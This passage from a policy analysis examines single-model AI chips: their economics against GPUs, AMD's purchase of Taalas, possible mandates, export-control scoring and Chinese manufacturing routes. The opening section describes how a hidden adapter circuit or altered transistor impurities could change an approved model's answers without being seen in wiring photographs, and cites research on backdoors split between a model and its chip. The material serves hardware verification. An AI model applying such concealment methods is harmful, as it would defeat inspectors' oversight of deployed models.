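A chip can contain exactly the approved weights and still have a circuit that nobody approved. An extra processor as simple as the 6502 would take up a negligible part of HC1. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which studies backdoors divided between a model and the chip that runs it, cites documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs.

The size of a chip limits what someone can hide in it. HC1 is already close to the largest chip a factory can print, so it has no room for a second model with 8 billion weights. But a hidden adapter would easily fit. With 0.22% as many weights as the model, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it would have about 18 million. At HC1's average of 6.6 transistors per weight, it would take up about 0.2% of the chip. Inspectors could therefore be fairly sure that a chip did not conceal another large model, but less sure that nothing in it could change the approved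 model's answers.

Photographs of the wiring might not reveal such a change. A transistor's behaviour depends partly on impurities that the factory adds to the silicon, and someone could alter these without changing the shape of any wire. To detect the alteration, inspectors would have to examine the transistors themselves, which is slower than photographing a few layers of metal.

### Whether an FPGA is easier to trust

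The risk of hidden circuits is also an argument for FPGAs. A saboteur at the factory can see what every part of a fixed chip will do, but cannot see this for a blank FPGA, because its user chooses the circuit after buying it. The user can also change the circuit's position, since the design software can start from a different random arrangement each time. This makes it hard to sabotage a particular adder in advance.

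This protection is incomplete. Every design uses the same circuits to load the bitstream and communicate with the outside, so a saboteur can attack those without knowing what the user will build. A saboteur could also attack the software that generates the bitstream.

The argument also depends on who needs to trust the chip. Users can trust an FPGA more because they decide what it does, but a regulator wants to take that decision away from them. In falkai's example of a country that imports a million chips, FPGAs would reassure a buyer worried about what the seller had hidden, but would not help a seller worried about what the buyer would run.

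FPGAs are better suited to small devices that must be shared by two parties who distrust each other. In a nuclear inspection, for example, the two countries could agree on a short description of a circuit and buy blank FPGAs from ordinary shops. They could take apart a random sample and load the circuit into the rest. An inspector of single-model chips could use a similar device to check signatures on adapters or compare a chip's answers with the expected ones, while the model stayed on the fixed chip.

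## Would single-model chips replace programmable ones?

Single-model chips would not stop anyone with access to a GPU from running a model without its safeguards. One GPU may be enough, since GPT-oss 120B fits in the memory of a single H100. To prevent this kind of misuse, single-model chips would have to replace almost every programmable chip that can run a capable model. Limiting training would require replacing fewer chips, because a frontier training run needs many thousands of them working together. If most of the world's AI chips could run only one model each, few organisations could collect enough programmable chips for such a run.

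Without a law, how far single-model chips replace programmable ones will depend mainly on cost and on how long buyers are content with the same model.

### The break-even volume

A fixed chip can cost less to make than a programmable chip that does the same job, but its maker has to pay for the design and masks (the NRE cost) before selling any. The two options cost the same at a volume of

N = NRE ÷ (cost of a programmable chip − cost of a fixed chip)

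Li estimates that a chip for a model with 1.1 billion weights costs $64 to make: $52 for the silicon, $8 for packaging and $4 for testing. If the NRE cost is $2.5 million, the middle of Li's range, and a programmable chip for the same model costs $200, a figure chosen only for illustration, each fixed chip saves $136 and the company breaks even at about 18,400 chips. At much higher volumes, the NRE cost per chip becomes small.

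| Chips made | NRE per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $250 | $314 |
| 100,000 | $25 | $89 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.50 | $66 |

The $52 for silicon assumes a chip of 520 square millimetres, but Li's formula gives 850. Only about 60 chips of that size fit on a $4,500 wafer, compared with Li's 115, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a fault. If 62% of the larger chips worked, a finished chip would cost about $132 and the break-even volume would double to roughly 37,000.

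Li's estimate for a model with 7 billion weights has bigger problems. The model needs eight chips of 460 square millimetres each, which Li prices at $14 apiece. At the smaller model's price per square millimetre, each chip would cost $46, and the finished set would cost about $420 instead of Li's $165. The eight chips also hold different layers of the model, so each needs its own masks, but Li counts the NRE cost only once. Paying it eight times would add $2,000 to the cost of each set in a run of 10,000, instead of the $250 Li allows. Sharing the lower masks between the chips, as Liu and colleagues propose, would reduce the NRE cost.

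The formula also assumes that both kinds of chip stay in use for the same time. If the owner of the $200 chip loads three models onto it, the owner of fixed chips has to buy three of them for $192. The $8 saving has to cover three payments of $2.5 million, so the company would need to sell about 940,000 chips of each kind to break even. With four models, the fixed chips cost $256, and the company could not break even at any volume. If the fixed chip also saved 20 watts for four hours a day, it would save about $8 in electricity over three years at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The break-even volume for three models would fall to about 460,000 chips of each kind, but a fourth model would still cost too much.

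Fixed chips therefore need a product that sells in large numbers and keeps its model for years. Li suggests medical diagnosis and the analysis of legal documents. These markets are specialised, though, and a hospital supplier may never sell 18,400 units. Phones sell in the millions, but their makers compete on new features and may not want to keep the same model for the life of the phone. Toys and household appliances fit better because they sell in large numbers and their owners rarely expect updates.

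### The cost of wiring in a large model

For a large model, the masks alone could make fixed hardware unaffordable. If every weight had its own circuit, GPT-oss 120B would need more than 200 sets of masks. At $30 million a set, they would cost over $6 billion. Liu and colleagues estimate that their own design, which uses shared masks and grouped inputs, would have a non-recurring engineering cost of $184 million for the first version. Masks account for $64.6 million of this, and the rest covers wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, software and services. Each later set of weights would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks.

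They also estimate an initial cost of $38 million for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and $462 million for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2 has 125 times as many weights but would cost only 12 times as much, partly because a larger set of chips can share more of its masks. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computers could therefore afford chips for even the largest models.

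Is the chip worth the money? Liu and colleagues compare it with 10,000 H100s over three years. They price the GPUs at $300 million, the servers and network at $150 million, the data centre at $35 million and the electricity at $45 million, for a total of $530.4 million. The fixed system would cost $186.2 million with one model, or $274.8 million with two yearly updates. They call it a single system in places, but the power and throughput match eight systems of sixteen chips. Together, the eight would generate 4.44 times as many tokens as the GPUs, so with yearly updates their throughput per dollar would be

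4.44 × 530.4 ÷ 274.8 ≈ 8.57

times that of the H100s.

This result depends on the doubtful figure of 45 tokens a second for one H100. If the GPU produced 8.57 times as many, or 386, the fixed system's cost advantage would disappear. GPT-oss uses only about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bits each. An H100 can read that much from memory about 1,300 times a second, and generating tokens at a third of that rate would make it as cost-effective as the fixed system, even with a single conversation.

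Higher volume would make the fixed design more competitive. If every set of chips costs the same to make, about $250 million of the $274.8 million pays for masks and design, and that amount would be the same for eighty systems as for eight. Eighty systems would cost roughly $494 million over three years, and an H100 would have to generate about 2,100 tokens a second to match them on cost. But those systems would produce 1.7 trillion tokens a day, all from one model, and only a company with an extremely popular model could use that many.

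### Replacing the model more often

Liu and colleagues assume that a company keeps a production model for about three years and updates its weights once a year. Models may change faster. In falkai's estimate, new frontier models appear about every six months. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median time that a model led Epoch AI's index of capabilities was about seven weeks. The table recalculates the three-year cost for both intervals, at $44.3 million per update. The last column shows how fast one H100 would have to be for the advantage to disappear.

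| Model replaced | Updates in three years | Total cost | Throughput per dollar, H100 = 1 | H100 tokens per second to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $186 million | 12.65 | 569 |
| Every year | 2 | $275 million | 8.57 | 386 |
| Every six months | 5 | $408 million | 5.78 | 260 |
| Every seven weeks | 22 | $1,161 million | 2.03 | 91 |

Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the fixed system would be twice as cost-effective as the GPUs even if its owner replaced every chip every seven weeks. With a more realistic speed for the H100, the fixed system would be less cost-effective than the GPUs even with yearly replacement, unless its owner ran many more than eight systems.

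The update price also covers only new weights. Developers often change a model's structure, for example by adding layers or experts, and Liu and colleagues leave support for such changes to future work. A new structure could need another full design at around $184 million. If two of the five changes in the six-month case were structural, the total would rise to $687 million and the advantage would fall to a factor of 3.4.

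Production time is another obstacle to building the leading model into a chip. Taalas takes two months to produce its chips, while the median leading model held its lead for seven weeks. A company that ordered chips on the day such a model came out would receive them after another model had overtaken it.

But most users do not need the leading model. A company that translates product descriptions can keep using the same model as long as its translations are good enough, even after better models appear. Fixed chips could take over much of this routine work, while GPUs continued to run the newest models and handle the hardest tasks. Restricting the routine work would improve safety less than restricting the work left on GPUs, because the models most likely to be dangerous are usually the most capable ones.

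Single-model chips would also compete with designs other than GPUs. Exstill's proposed chip, which has a fixed architecture but loadable weights, would avoid much of the same memory traffic and let its owner change models without new masks. If such chips work as well as their designers expect, a buyer could replace GPUs without accepting a fixed model.

### Why fixed chips took over Bitcoin mining

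Fixed hardware has displaced general-purpose chips before, in Bitcoin mining. To add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, a miner takes an 80-byte summary of the block, inserts a trial number and puts it through a function called SHA-256 twice. If the result is below a target, the miner earns a reward. Otherwise, the miner tries another number. People did this on ordinary CPUs in 2009, then on GPUs from 2010, then on FPGAs, and from 2013 on ASICs that can only calculate SHA-256. Soon nobody could mine bitcoin profitably on anything else.

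Bitcoin mining suits fixed hardware unusually well. Every miner does the same calculation, which has not changed since 2009. Most of the network would have to agree to change it, including miners whose ASICs would become worthless. A miner's expected income is also proportional to the number of attempts they make, so a miner earns more as soon as they switch to a chip that makes more attempts with the same electricity.

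The developers of Monero, another digital currency, changed its mining function several times in 2018 and 2019 to make ASICs useless. They then adopted RandomX, in which miners run randomly generated programs, a task that suits ordinary CPUs best. The release of a new AI model every few months has much the same effect on a chip that holds the old one, although AI companies don't release models in order to defeat chip makers.

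The Bitcoin case offers limited support for a policy of restriction because ASICs replaced GPUs only for mining Bitcoin. GPUs stayed on the market, and their owners used them to mine other currencies, play games and train neural networks. If single-model chips similarly took over routine AI work, people could still buy GPUs for other uses.

### What AMD bought

On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, which cites AMD's quarterly report for the price. AMD agreed to pay about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, a lot for a company founded in 2023 that had presented one demonstration chip, but up to $1.4 billion of that is due only if certain conditions are met.

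AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its range of AI accelerators and to build systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. It has not said that it expects single-model chips to replace GPUs. A month before AMD announced the acquisition, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that no single kind of chip suits every job, but that GPUs would remain the majority of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models (reported in Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*). Su has an interest in saying so because AMD sells GPUs, but AMD now also owns the leading maker of single-model chips and would profit if they replaced GPUs.

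In a combined system, for example, a small model in a fixed chip could draft several tokens at high speed, and a larger model on the GPU could check them all in one pass and keep the correct ones. AMD has not announced such a product, but drafting would be a natural use for a chip like HC1. The fixed chip would make the GPU faster and more valuable, and the system would remain as programmable as before.

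The analyst firm Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD is also buying Taalas's two-month process for turning a model into a chip, as AI agents make it much cheaper to start a new chip design. Cheaper design would help most when a model's structure changes. It would do little for an ordinary update in Liu and colleagues' design, where masks account for 83% of the cost.

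Nvidia made a larger inference deal in December 2025, when it agreed to license technology from Groq. SiliconANGLE reports that the deal was worth $20 billion, about seven times as much as the other deal. In March, Nvidia presented a chip called Groq 3. Groq's earlier chips keep their weights in SRAM, so the owner can replace them to run a different model. Both deals show that specialised inference hardware has a market, but only the smaller one is evidence of demand for fixed weights.

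### More AI, or fewer GPUs

If single-model chips succeed commercially, they could either reduce the number of GPUs in the world or just add to the total amount of AI. These outcomes have opposite effects on safety.

The chips would make routine AI extremely cheap to run. HC1 uses about 200 watts, according to Futurum, or 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost 46 cents at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running all day at Taalas's stated speed, it would write about 1.5 billion tokens. The 46 cents doesn't cover the chip, the computer around it or the cooling, but the price of electricity would no longer discourage anyone from generating text in bulk, including people who write spam or propaganda.

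Liu and colleagues expect the speed of their design to make new applications possible and increase the total volume of inference, which they count as an economic benefit because more use spreads the cost of the masks. For safety, this means that more efficient chips would not necessarily reduce the number of AI systems to supervise. Bitcoin is a partial parallel, since miners used far more electricity in total after ASICs had made each attempt much cheaper. But the network automatically makes mining harder as more machines join, a rule with no equivalent in the demand for text, so the total electricity used depends mostly on the value of the reward.

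Single-model chips could also free GPUs for training. Suppose a company owns 100,000 GPUs and uses 60,000 of them to serve customers. If single-model chips took over half of that work, the company could use 70,000 GPUs for training instead of 40,000. Its training capacity would rise by 75%, but a count of its GPUs would not show the increase.

The effect could go the other way if factories made single-model chips instead of GPUs, because less hardware would then be available for a sudden, secret training effort. Whether this happens depends on what limits the supply of GPUs. If the limit is silicon, each wafer used for single-model chips is one fewer for GPUs. But HC1 needs neither the fast external memory nor the complex packaging that large GPUs use, as *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* explains. If memory or packaging is the limit, a manufacturer can make chips like HC1 without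 making fewer GPUs. Liu and colleagues' design would compete with GPUs more directly, since each of its chips has its own stacks of fast memory.

AMD plans to sell the two kinds of chip together, which suggests that, at least at first, single-model chips would add to the supply of AI chips rather than replace programmable ones. Without a limit on GPUs or on training, the commercial success of single-model chips could therefore speed up AI development as well as spread it.

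### What a mandate would have to cover

If the market does not replace programmable chips with single-model ones, a government could try to require the switch. Lawmakers would first have to decide which chips to restrict. Data-centre GPUs are the obvious target, but restricting only those would not stop people from running small models. A model with 8 billion weights takes up only 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card or laptop. Extending the law to every chip that can run such a model would cover most modern computers.

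The law would also have to cover chips with a fixed architecture and loadable weights, since their owners can replace the model. It would need to specify how much writable memory a single-model chip may contain and whether the maker may include adapters. And it would have to apply to rented computers, because someone who cannot buy a GPU can rent one in another country over the internet.

A ban on programmable chips would need exemptions. Every model in a single-model chip is first trained on programmable hardware, so a complete ban would prevent anyone from training new models. Weather forecasters, drug researchers and film studios also use GPUs for work that no single-model chip can do. A workable law would probably allow programmable chips in licensed facilities and require single-model chips for large-scale inference elsewhere. The strictest controls would then apply to the licensed facilities,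 where inspectors would still have to find out what the programmable chips are doing.

Existing hardware would weaken the law for years. If sales of programmable chips stopped and owners retired a fifth of their remaining stock every year, about 6.6 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would still be working after five years. Scarcity would also give owners a reason to keep their chips longer.

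The cost would fall most heavily on people who need a model that few others use. A model for a small language or a rare disease might need only 1,000 chips. With a non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost of $2.5 million, each chip would cost $2,500 before manufacturing. On GPUs, the same users could share hardware with everyone else. A government could pay for the chips or let these users run their models in a licensed facility.

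A mandate would therefore be least burdensome where it changed the least. A law against mining bitcoin on GPUs would burden almost no one today, but it would also achieve almost nothing, because miners have already switched to single-purpose chips. Buyers who still choose programmable chips do so because they want to change what the chips run, and they would resist a mandate much more strongly.

### How export rules would classify the chips

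American export rules treat AI chips mainly according to how much arithmetic they can do. The rules that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 calculate a chip's total processing performance as

2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The score uses the bit length of the larger number in each multiplication. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China and some other countries. A chip that scores 1,600 or more also needs one if it has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A lower tier covers some chips below these limits. An H100 scores about 15,800.

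HC1 would be close to the line. At 17,000 tokens a second, its 8 billion weights require 136 trillion multiplications a second. If the numbers it multiplies by the weights have 8 bits, the score is

2 × 136 × 8 = 2,176

or 2.7 per square millimetre, which is just outside both tiers. With 16-bit numbers, the score is 4,352, or 5.3 per square millimetre, which puts the chip in the lower tier. The rules count the theoretical peak, not the speed for one user, so the official score could be higher.

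Whether Liu and colleagues' design exceeds the limit depends almost entirely on how its operations are counted. Each chip performs about 80 trillion multiplications a second, for a score of about 1,300 with 8-bit numbers. But most of its circuits are idle at any moment, because few experts are active and the rest of the system cannot supply inputs fast enough. If every wired weight processed one bit in each tick of the 1-gigahertz clock, each chip would score about 15 million, more than 3,000 times the limit. A literal reading of "theoretical peak" could therefore make this the most tightly controlled chip in the world, while a count of useful work would leave it below the limit.

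Neither count depends on whether the owner can change the model, so an HC1 and a GPU with the same score would be treated the same, although only the GPU can run or help train another model. If the US government wanted buyers abroad to choose single-model chips, it would need to exempt those chips, define "fixed weights" precisely, and have a way to verify that a chip's weights are fixed.

Rules based on memory would fail to cover single-model chips for a different reason. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of licences to export chips to China if the chips fell below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is a sensible measure for a GPU, but HC1 can be very fast without external memory.

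A fixed chip also contains its model's weights, so selling the chip abroad exports them too, which matters if the developer wants to keep them secret.

### A design from China

Taalas is Canadian and now belongs to an American company, but Liu and colleagues work in China, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China, and Cambricon, an AI chipmaker that the US government put under export restrictions in December 2022. American rules on which models a company may build into hardware would not bind them. They also did not need permission to use GPT-oss, because OpenAI had published the model's weights.

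China has a stronger reason than most countries to consider such chips. Its companies cannot freely buy the best GPUs, so they gain more from a design that produces more tokens per square millimetre of silicon. Liu and colleagues want to reduce cost, energy use and carbon emissions. Nothing in their paper suggests a government programme or any interest in restricting what users can run.

Making the chips in China would be difficult. The design uses a 5-nanometre process with extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers, and Chinese factories cannot buy the machines for this. Each chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, whose export to China the US restricted in December 2024. Chinese manufacturers could try a less advanced process, but the chips would be larger and slower. Taalas has shown that a small model fits on one 6-nanometre chip. Li's design is intended for a 28-nanometre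 process, which Chinese manufacturers could easily use, although Li's area estimates are too optimistic.

Liu and colleagues put the weights in separate layers that can be made with older deep ultraviolet equipment. Chinese factories already have this equipment, so they could add a model to blank wafers from another factory. The factory supplying the wafers would not know which model the chips would run, and neither would a government that inspected only that factory. To approve models before they are built into chips, a government would have to control every factory able to add the layers holding the weights, and many more factories can do that than can make the whole chip.
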